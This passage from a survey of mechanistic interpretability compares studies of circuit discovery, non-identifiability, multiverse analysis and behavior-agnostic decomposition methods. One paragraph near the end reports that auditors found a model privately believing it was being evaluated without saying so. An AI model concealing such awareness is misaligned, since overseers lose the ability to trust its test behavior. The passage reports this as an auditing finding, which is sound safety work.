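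They also asked whether training a model with very few nonzero weights would force it to use one circuit for all templates. In the code models from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose about as much, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for every task.

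Wu and colleagues informally think of a task as a set of prompts that a person could answer with one algorithm. They suggest defining it instead as a set of prompts that engage the same circuit, but admit that there is no principled way to tell which prompts do, so "the notion of a task remains elusive". If a task is defined this way, the claim that it has a single circuit is also true by definition, and no experiment could refute it.

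If prompts were grouped into tasks by the circuit they use, the tasks would also differ between models. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) on sentences with two name orders and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters by whether the indirect object or the subject came first, and wording had little effect. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small clusters that followed the wording.

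Their method, ACC++, needs one run of the model and no comparison prompts. When an attention head attends to a word, ACC++ traces which earlier components wrote the information that caused the head to attend to that word. Two circuits can therefore contain the same head and still differ in the signals that reach it.

One of GPT-2 small's Name Mover Heads uses different signals to find the indirect object depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the Name Mover finds the name by that mark. When the indirect object comes first, the head relies on more general cues about parallel and repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and they fit better than chance for only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, so Franco and colleagues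 call the interpretations suggestive.

The transfer scores from Rai and colleagues partly support them. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on sentences with the indirect object first scored 0.52 on sentences with the subject first, where the circuit found on those sentences scored 0.85. In the other direction, the subject-first circuit scored 0.55 and the indirect-object-first circuit scored 0.59, close enough to count as transfer.

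### When both names repeat

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested how far the 2022 IOI circuit extends beyond its original templates in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. That circuit is thought to work by dropping the name that occurs twice, which gives no answer when both names occur twice. The researchers therefore used prompts that mention Mary again, for example by adding "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives someone a drink.

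| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | 2022 circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

GPT-2 small got worse as "Mary" was repeated, but the circuit did not, and it outperformed the full model on both new kinds of prompt. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The 2022 circuit feeds the Duplicate Token Heads only from the second "John". Mean ablation removes the other paths, so the information that "Mary" also repeats is lost. The circuit therefore always suppresses "John", which is the correct name to suppress in these prompts.

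They then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found ones with the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus ten more connections for each extra mention of "Mary". The faithfulness of these circuits was 0.765 and 0.778. This suggests that GPT-2 small handles the harder sentences by extending the original mechanism.

In the study by Rai and colleagues, the sentences with an extra clause also repeat both names. In Llama, the circuit found on these longer sentences scored 0.92 on ordinary IOI, slightly above the ordinary circuit's 0.90. The ordinary circuit scored only 0.83 on the longer sentences, compared with 0.98 for the circuit found on them. These results fit the idea that the longer-sentence circuit extends the ordinary one. The results in GPT-2 small don't fit it, because there the ordinary circuit transferred to the longer sentences, while the longer-sentence circuit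 fell short on ordinary IOI.

### Grouping the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which sorts the prompts into groups and then runs the usual search on each group separately. Their program scores every connection on each prompt and keeps the smallest set that carries 99% of the total attribution. It then compresses each prompt's pattern of kept connections to 20 numbers and clusters prompts with similar patterns. The program has no labels showing which task or variant a prompt belongs to.

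This worked well on mixtures of tasks. In all three models, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, and in GPT-2 small the circuits for sequence completion scored close to zero on almost all IOI prompts.

Within a task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, between 87% and 100% of the prompts fell into clusters made up mostly of their own variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The clusters' circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two of the seven for random splits. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splits.

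The team also used a standard statistic to choose the number of clusters for mixtures of tasks. Within a single task, however, the statistic typically gave about ten clusters when there were two or three variants, so the team had to set the number by hand. A researcher with an unsorted dataset would not know the right number.

Clusters can also reflect differences that hardly affect the result. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums written in symbols, such as "10 + 50 =", from questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?", but each variant's circuit lost at most 0.03 on the other's prompts. This example shows why the clusters need testing, and Rai and colleagues treat them as hypotheses about mechanisms.

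### Different circuits that do the same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* challenges the inference that different circuits mean different mechanisms. The researchers kept the task and template fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the same five words again, and has to produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, matched for word length, or from a control set sampled in proportion to frequency. The researchers ran three ACDC searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

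The circuits seemed to specialize. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, though the difference in Jaccard overlap was only 0.013 to 0.032. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger than circuits for common ones.

To test whether these differences had any effect, the researchers counted how many of the five conditions used each connection. They started with the core that all five shared, added the connections found in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. If those connections served a special purpose, they should have helped mainly in the condition where the search had found them. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points in that condition and 73.3 points in the others, a ratio of 0.97. In the other models, the ratio was between 0.81 and 0.96. Adding the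 same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

The core connections, which appeared in at least three of the five conditions, were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The connections found in only one condition were also unstable, since only 1% or 2% of them appeared in all three searches, compared with 57% to 82% of the core connections. The paper calls this mismatch "phantom specialization".

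An interchange test led to the same conclusion. The researchers took the residual stream at the final position of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another prompt. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the inserted prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. But the swap worked best late in the network, where the answer is largely determined. The test therefore shows that the model stores its answers in a common format across bands, but it is weaker evidence that the model computes them in the same way.

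A negative result is informative only if the method could have found a difference, so the researchers trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt tells the model whether to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. In those six, the overlap between circuits was 0.79 when they were for the same rule and 0.21 when they were for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they use different kinds of components. Detecting two mechanisms that share most of their heads would be a harder test.

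The team repeated the core of the study with another 75 circuits, this time for subject-verb agreement. Connections specific to one band were again almost as useful on the others, with ratios of 0.94 to 0.99. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger on this task, so that part of the first result may apply only to copying.

### Keeping a connection or keeping a whole component

These results also depend on which connections researchers leave intact when they evaluate a circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to 40 later components and the search selects one of those connections. Edge-level evaluation preserves that connection and ablates the other 39, while source-level evaluation preserves all 40 because the head belongs to the circuit.

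*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points, and in the largest model from about 12% to nearly full accuracy. Source-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit look complete. It also hides differences between circuits that use the same heads but connect them differently. The paper says most earlier comparisons worked at the level of heads or sources, and recommends edge-level scores as the main measure.

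### How small a difference could have escaped

In the copying experiment, the connections specific to a band helped their own band by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than the others, a statistically significant difference in all five models. The smallest advantage on a circuit's own band that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

The researchers attribute this remainder to the use of comparison prompts for ablation, because it disappeared under zero ablation and lost significance under mean ablation. Neither check is decisive. Zero ablation left the circuits in the three larger models almost unable to do the task, so little advantage remained to measure. Under mean ablation, the gap in the one-billion-parameter model grew from 2.8 to 6.9 points, so a smaller effect can't explain the loss of significance. Some real specialization may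 exist, although it would be small compared with what the circuits share.

The study also gave each connection a single result for all token positions and did not examine separate signals within a component, so it could not detect the kind of difference that Franco and colleagues found in the Name Mover Head.

### Structure, transfer and what was varied

Much of the conflict comes from using overlap to test whether two mechanisms differ. The table compares four cases by overlap and by how well each circuit works on the other prompts. For the first two cases, from Rai and colleagues, it shows faithfulness in both directions. For the other two, from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, it shows average accuracy.

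| Prompts compared | Jaccard overlap | Prompts' own circuit | Borrowed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in symbols and in words, Llama | 0.35 | 0.93 and 0.97 | 0.90 and 1.00 |
| IOI with names and with letters, Llama | 0.38 | 0.90 and 0.92 | 0.79 and 0.78 |
| Copying words of different frequency, Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |
| Copying and memorized recall, tiny transformers | 0.21 | 99.9% | 57.7% |

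Overlap depends on circuit size and search method, so it isn't strictly comparable between the two studies. But the first two rows use the same model, method and circuit size, and their overlap is nearly the same, even though the circuits for sums are almost interchangeable and those for IOI are not. Among all 136 pairs, median overlap was 0.54 for those that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for the seven that failed in both directions.

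Judged by transfer, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Rai and colleagues claim distinct mechanisms for only seven pairs. The frequency study also found lopsided transfer. In its largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached 71.7% on rarer ones. By Rai and colleagues' criterion, this could well have counted as one-way transfer. The frequency study's researchers attribute the difference to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of what the smaller ones use.

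The studies also varied different features of the prompts. Changing how common a word is keeps each word's position and role the same, so there is little reason to expect the model to need another procedure. Changing the order of the names, or which of eight boxes the question is about, alters the cues that lead to the answer. The two kinds of change can be compared fairly directly on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-160M, where Wu and colleagues found that circuits differed by template. When only the frequency of the nouns changed, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much (0.69) as circuits from repeated searches within a band (0.71). Wu and colleagues did not systematically test whether circuits from one template work on another, so some of the differences they found may be phantom specialization too.

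Successful transfer does not show that the model uses the same mechanism on both sets of prompts either, because a large circuit can contain two mechanisms, as the mixture of sums and boxes did. A circuit that keeps a whole connection also keeps every signal that travels along it, so it could transfer perfectly between two name orders even if the Name Mover Head uses a different cue to find the name in each.

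## How many circuits fit one behavior

Two searches can return different circuits because the researchers specified the behavior differently, and those circuits need not conflict. Two searches can also return different circuits for the same specification if the model contains several that meet it. These circuits are competing explanations of the same behavior, and researchers could not choose between them by describing the behavior more clearly. Interpretability researchers call this problem non-identifiability, a term from statistics, where a quantity is non-identifiable if even unlimited data could not determine its value.

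Researchers who ignore non-identifiability can mistake it for an effect of the definition. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, repeating the searches at a single word frequency made the "phantom specialization" easier to spot. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from those repeated searches had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.385, hardly more than the 0.366 for circuits from different frequencies.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

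The clearest evidence of non-identifiability comes from networks so small that researchers can check every circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. This behavior is almost unambiguous, but a network could compute it in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds.

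One of the two search methods, "where-then-what", first located circuits by running every subnetwork on its own. It found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. The search then looked for logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that matched each neuron's activity. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

The "what-then-where" search starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. To test a match, the researchers changed an intermediate result to its value on another input, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether the algorithm and the network still gave the same output. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, some for each, so by this test the network implements both.

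These counts probably exaggerate the number of distinct mechanisms, since two of the 85 circuits may differ only by an unnecessary connection. But the network also met the criteria for running two different algorithms, which is a problem however the circuits are counted.

The median number of explanations found by the where-then-what search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model is much larger than these networks but also has to do much more, so it's hard to predict from these results whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

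Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. An engineer who only wants to predict or control the output can use any of the 85 circuits. Physicists likewise accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things and make the same predictions. But the explanatory pluralism that Williams and colleagues defend does not cover this case, because pluralists mostly allow different explanations for different purposes, and here the purpose was fixed. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs still has no answer.

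### Two IOI circuits that share 4% of their connections

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, which form too many possible circuits to check them all. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one IOI circuit, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Each circuit chose the right name on every prompt when the rest of the model was set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of prompts, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

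The intact model may not rely on a circuit that can do the task alone. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran the model with each circuit removed in turn, and it chose the right name on about 46% of prompts, slightly worse than guessing. This is puzzling, because removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second one's connections in place. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or other parts of the model interfere with a circuit that works in isolation. Both explanations make it harder to accept their view that the intact model has several mechanisms that each support the task independently.

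Across 20 runs, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and shared only 11 connections. Three of those connections were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and a single attention head to the output.

This head is one of the 2022 study's Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. The chain supplies the information the head copies, but not the information that determines where it attends. If the head spreads its attention evenly, it will suppress the repeated name more than the name that occurs once, so the correct name will usually score higher. That would explain how such a small circuit can succeed, but it would also mean that the circuit works quite differently from the one described in the 2022 study.

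The intact model doesn't need the whole chain. Removing any one of the three connections left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is odd, because removing one connection should already break the chain.

Removing all three connections from the IOI circuits found in the earlier runs lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, so those circuits did need them. When Chen and colleagues barred the three from a new search, it found no IOI circuit with accuracy above 80%, but separate searches on each order of the names found sparse, accurate circuits without them. The researchers conclude that the three are indispensable only if IOI counts as a single task. This is partly an effect of the definition, because limiting the prompts to one name order makes the task easier. If the recipient always comes first, a circuit can be right every time by choosing the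 first name, without detecting that the other one repeats.

Fewer circuits also fit when the output measure is stricter. In searches from different random starting points, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 0.34 when circuits had to match the model's full output distribution, but by 0.06 when the search rewarded only the correct name.

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about two sets of connections that barely overlap yet contribute almost equally to the output. If the resulting error in the logits is less than half of the top answer's lead over the next one, both circuits will give the same answers as the model. The theorem assumes that such sets exist, which is most of what a skeptic would dispute. The argument for expecting them in a real model is that its connections form an enormous number of subsets, so some should match by coincidence.

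### Turning Scar into Simba

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) made an exhaustive search feasible in trained language models by considering only 12 neurons at a time. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but the model first has to identify the main character, Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons from the MLP blocks and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. The model then answered "Simba". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never changed an answer in this way.

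Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. On the Lion King question, four were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. For many questions, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the model's preference:

| Model | Questions where the 12 neurons changed the preference | Of those, questions with two disjoint subsets that did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
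| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with an original logit difference below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a higher one. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data, so it needs testing on new data. The pattern is plausible, though, because small logit differences are easier to reverse. The number of alternatives therefore depends partly on the criterion of success, here a changed preference, and on how close each prompt is to meeting it.

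None of these subsets is a complete circuit. Yavuz changed activations only at the last token and chose the 12 neurons mostly for their individual effects, so the experiment could have missed alternatives elsewhere in the model.

### New samples of the same prompts

Searches use a limited number of prompts, so circuits can also differ through sampling error. Unlike non-identifiability, this error shrinks with more data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this error by redrawing each set of prompts 100 times, with repeats allowed, and rerunning the search each time. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

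Part of the variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of ablating a connection typically varied between prompts by about half its average. The fast estimate that most searches use varied by more than its average. A better estimate, such as the one Wu and colleagues propose, can reduce this extra variation but not the variation in the exact effects.

The search settings also affected which circuit was found. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two circuits for the Greater-Than task had an overlap of only 0.09. They could be real alternatives, although each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. On IOI, however, every setting gave a circuit of at most 12 connections that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits fail at the task, the differences among them are not evidence that several circuits can do it.

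*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent within a task. But ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own circuit, so the stable parts may be ones the model needs for nearly every task. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their task but far less consistent.

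### 15,840 ways to study one task

Mahale measured all these sources of disagreement together, for IOI in GPT-2 small. The design, called multiverse analysis, comes from psychology. *IPMAN* (2026) credits it to Steegen and colleagues, who proposed in 2016 running an analysis on every version of the data that reasonable processing choices could produce.

Mahale varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the comparison prompts, the output measure, the rule for circuit size, the prompt version, and the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts. Each combination is called a "specification" here, a broader term than "task specification" because it also covers the search objective and the sample. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications.

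A program then turned each circuit into the kind of claim a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Each claim described the circuit as lying mainly in early, middle or late layers and as sparse, moderate or distributed, which allowed nine possible claims. Only 7,561 specifications produced a circuit and therefore a claim. Two of them chosen at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time, compared with a maximum of about 89% if all nine claims were equally common. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", made up 41.1% of the total, and "late layers, sparse" 28.5%.

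| What the two specifications have in common | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Version of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Comparison prompts | 70.9% |
| Method of ablation | 70.1% |
| Output measure | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also removed from the claim | 27.1% |

Sampling error cannot be the main cause, because fixing the seed changed almost nothing. Of the seven choices, the output measure mattered most. Circuit size mattered even more, but it results from those choices. The study included only two versions of the prompts, so it provides little evidence about how much wording matters in general.

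### Which circuits are behind the result

The surviving specifications over-represent one of the four output measures, "comprehensiveness", which scores how much the model loses without the circuit. The size rule yielded no acceptable circuit for 52.3% of the 15,840 specifications. It removed 63% of those that used KL divergence, 68% of those that used the logit difference and 78% of those that scored the circuit's performance on its own, but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the claims, instead of the 25% it would have in a balanced sample.

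A third of the surviving circuits (2,492) have only ten connections. The smallest circuits chose correctly between the two names about 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-2 small is right about 99% of the time, so these circuits don't reproduce the behavior they are supposed to explain.

The tiny circuits strongly affect the results. If the claim in the last row of the table keeps the size term, 27.5% of pairs disagree. Based on the counts Mahale gives for each size, about 87% of those disagreements are between two circuits of ten connections. The tiny circuits also lower the overlap figures. The median pair of circuits shares 4% of its connections, but about 18% of all pairs compare a circuit of ten connections with one of 10,000, so their overlap cannot exceed 0.1%.

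At the other extreme, all circuits of 5,000 connections gave the same claim, as did all circuits of 10,000. This agreement is also uninformative, because random circuits of that size touch every head and MLP block and always give the same claim too. The more convincing evidence of instability comes from the middle of the range. Circuits of 1,000 connections gave different claims in 51% of pairs, and circuits of 2,000 in 57%, but there are fewer than 700 of these. All the evidence comes from one model and one task. Mahale considers this the limitation most likely to change the numbers and has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M.

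### When a claim is stable enough to file

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a company may file such a claim. The company first lists every analytic choice that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each. It publishes the program that turns circuits into claims, runs the whole grid, and finds the share π* of specifications that give the most common claim. The claim is stable enough to file at tolerance α if

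π* ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of specifications have to agree. The IOI claim reached 41.1% agreement, and even the vaguest statement in the study, which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9%. The company also has to report how many specifications it discarded and how the results break down.

The rule is practical because a regulator need not decide which method is correct. But it tests only agreement, and a claim can be stable because it is uninformative. A company that considered only circuits of 10,000 connections would have a π* of 100%, as would a company that drew its circuits at random.

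*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns of this kind of error. Its title refers to a study in which standard brain-imaging methods found apparent social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper reports that interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and it recommends testing every finding against explicit alternatives. Mahale made such a test by comparing the IOI circuits with random ones. At fixed size, the real circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%, so the real circuits carry some information. The filing rule would be stronger if it required this comparison.

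The rule also weights every specification equally, so the result depends on how many variants of each choice the company lists. According to *IPMAN*, scholars of multiverse analysis tend to reject interpretations that focus on the estimates and favor those that focus on the specifications behind them.

Some of the seven choices change the question, which is a more basic difficulty. Mahale treats "early layers" and "late layers" as contradictory claims about the same behavior. They conflict if the analysts used the same prompts, comparison prompts and output measure, but both could be right if one analyst measured the logit difference and the other the full distribution. The law calls for companies to provide "the general logic" of a system, which doesn't specify what to measure. If a regulator fixed the task specification, that would remove this ambiguity, and the remaining disagreement would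 come from non-identifiability and the search method.

### Are the circuits interchangeable?

A critic could reply that the 7,561 circuits are different routes to the same result, so the conflicting claims do no harm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this reply, since its circuits differed in structure but worked on each other's prompts.

Mahale tested the objection by checking whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. The two circuits in a pair agreed on 60% of prompts, but most of that agreement would be expected by chance given their overall accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

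This answer is weak for the smallest circuits. Two circuits with chance-level accuracy will agree only by coincidence, so their low agreement doesn't show whether two working circuits would be interchangeable. The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy for every model but the smallest, so the two studies examined quite different kinds of circuits.

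Kappa was also below 0.05 for the largest circuits, whose accuracy reached 95%. But two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts would agree on 90.5% of them even if their mistakes were unrelated, and Mahale's agreed on up to 92%. The low kappa therefore reflects disagreement on the few prompts where either circuit fails. These circuits are nearly interchangeable if the target behavior is the ability to name the recipient, but not if it is whatever GPT-2 small does on each prompt. In that case, at most a few of them could reproduce its errors accurately. Zhang and colleagues found that even circuits with excellent faithfulness scores reproduced few of those errors.

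*CIRCUS* (2026) reports such results without choosing one circuit. It runs the search under many settings, counts how often each connection appears, and sorts the connections into a stable core, a part that depends on the settings, and noise. The evidence so far comes from models with one to two billion parameters and short factual prompts. The result also depends on which settings the researcher includes. If they all share one task specification, an unstable connection suggests that several circuits fit the behavior equally well or that the search is unreliable. If the output measure or comparison prompts also vary, the settings may define different behaviors, and a connection may be unstable because it belongs to the mechanism for only some of them.

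## Methods that begin without a chosen behavior

Every search described so far starts from a named behavior, and a skeptic could object that this is why the mechanism found depends on how the behavior is defined. Researchers could instead divide the whole model into its natural parts without choosing a behavior, then check which parts are active when the model refuses a request or names the recipient of a drink. The parts would then be the same whichever behavior they wanted to explain.

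Several methods come close to starting without a chosen behavior. They remove some of the choices, most often the comparison prompt, but each still needs a body of text and a rule about what to preserve. People also usually reintroduce a target behavior when they use the parts a method finds to explain something.

### Sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few features, which are directions in a long list called a dictionary. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained such dictionaries on GPT-2 with the usual objective:

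- f = ReLU(W_E x + b), the strength of each feature, where ReLU turns negative values into 0
- x̂ = W_D f, the activation rebuilt from the features
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the strengths in f)

The first term of the loss penalizes errors in the reconstructed activation, and the second penalizes the use of many features. Neither refers to a task or a right answer.

The loss still determines which parts of an activation the dictionary keeps. Suppose a piece of an activation has size a and lies along a dictionary direction of length 1, at right angles to the other directions. Recording it with strength f adds (a − f)² + λf to the loss, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at 0 if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the dictionary with the lowest loss drops any such piece smaller than 0.2, however much the model's answer depends on it. The method therefore targets the size of the activity,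 which may be a poor guide to its effect.

Ge and colleagues also used transcoders, which have the same kind of loss but predict an MLP block's output from its input. The connection between an earlier feature and a transcoder feature then has the same weight on every prompt, as long as the model's attention doesn't change. Findings about that connection from one sentence are therefore likely to hold for others.

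Researchers build an attribution graph to explain a particular output. They run the model on a prompt, pick an output node such as the logit of "Mary", and work backward. Each feature's score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the chosen node with respect to that feature. The researchers drop features that score below a threshold. Anthropic's circuit tracing, published on its Transformer Circuits Thread site in March 2025, similarly follows the computation behind a model's response to a single prompt.

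Choosing the prompt, the output node and the threshold specifies most of the task. For example, the hypothetical component A from earlier raises the logits of both names equally. It would appear in a graph traced from "Mary", but its effects would cancel in a graph traced from the difference between "Mary" and "John".

These methods let researchers start somewhere other than the model's answer. Ge and colleagues found an early feature in GPT-2 that is active inside square brackets. Without having to design a bracket task, they traced it back to a feature for opening brackets that activates it and one for closing brackets that suppresses it. On IOI, they found subtle differences between the circuits for sentences that mention Mary first and those that mention John first. Earlier studies had pooled the two kinds of sentences.

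A person or a language model also has to label each feature, usually by looking at the text that activates it, so the label depends on that text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative during training.

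Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used this method and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. A circuit search would have needed prompts already known to produce that belief. The auditors still had to decide that the unstated belief mattered, and they checked the descriptions with independent methods.

### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

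A dictionary describes a model's activations rather than the weights that compute them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore proposed splitting the weights into components. The components should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Without the last condition, a researcher could treat the whole model as one component.

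Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output for a given input. It keeps the components with the largest effects and trains them to reproduce the full model's output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with a small error.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the fixed number of kept components with a learned "causal importance" g for each component on each input. Training multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1, so a component with g = 1 stays intact and one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. Another term in the loss pushes g toward 0, so a component should keep a high g only if the output depends on it.

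Random ablations can miss a harmful combination, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary that looks for the worst one. If two parts cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does, so both should count as important. Their loss has five weighted terms:

loss = β₁ × (KL divergence from the original model under adversarial ablation) + β₂ × (the same under random ablation) + β₃ × (total importance) + β₄ × (a penalty for parts that are important on many inputs) + β₅ × (the size of whatever the parts leave out)

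This approach avoids two of the choices that cause problems in circuit searches. It uses no comparison prompt, so whatever two prompts share can't cancel out. The result also doesn't depend on a single replacement value, because the parts have to hold up under many degrees of ablation.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices, all except those that convert tokens to vectors and back, into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 were in use, and on average 205 were important at any one token. The table gives the error in predicting the next token and the share of the original training the model needed to reach the same error.

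| Parts kept | Prediction error | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The difference between the errors is small, but late in training even a small improvement takes a great deal of computation. With only the important parts, the model predicts text about as well as it did a tenth of the way through its training. The decomposition also fails under a longer search for harmful ablations, with the KL divergence rising from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say complete robustness might not be desirable, but they don't regard the decomposition as robust at 160 steps.

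In return, the parts don't have to follow the model's architecture. Many of the parts in the attention layers span several heads. One pair works together to detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". A circuit made of whole heads would mix that computation with whatever else those heads do. The team also used the parts to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

The text and the KL divergence define the target. The method averages its loss over samples of text from the Pile, a large public collection. Bushnaq and colleagues counted a part as in use if its average importance was above one in a million. A mechanism that mattered at fewer than one token in a million would fall below that cutoff, even if it produced the behavior a safety researcher cared about most. IOI circuits have the same problem on a smaller scale, since they fail to reproduce the model's rare mistakes.

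Bushnaq and colleagues also choose specific behaviors at the end of their method. To build circuits from the parts, they added a step they call "pruning for specific behaviors", and their two case studies are choosing a gendered possessive pronoun and closing brackets.

### Learning which heads a dataset needs

Causal head gating needs less preparation than a circuit search. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, put a gate on every attention head, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. They froze the model and adjusted the gates to minimize

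−log P(target text | prompt, gates) − λ × (a term that grows as the gates open)

They did this twice for each dataset, once with a positive λ, which nudges the gates open, and once with a negative λ, which nudges them shut. A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays open both times, "interfering" if its gate stays shut both times, and "irrelevant" if its gate opens with the positive λ and shuts with the negative one.

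The method needs no templates or comparison prompts, and the target text can include a long chain of reasoning, so it works on problems that have little in common. Nam and colleagues mention two mathematics questions that no single template could cover, one about an infinite sum of cosines and one about the complex solutions of an equation. The method learns only one number per head, so fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

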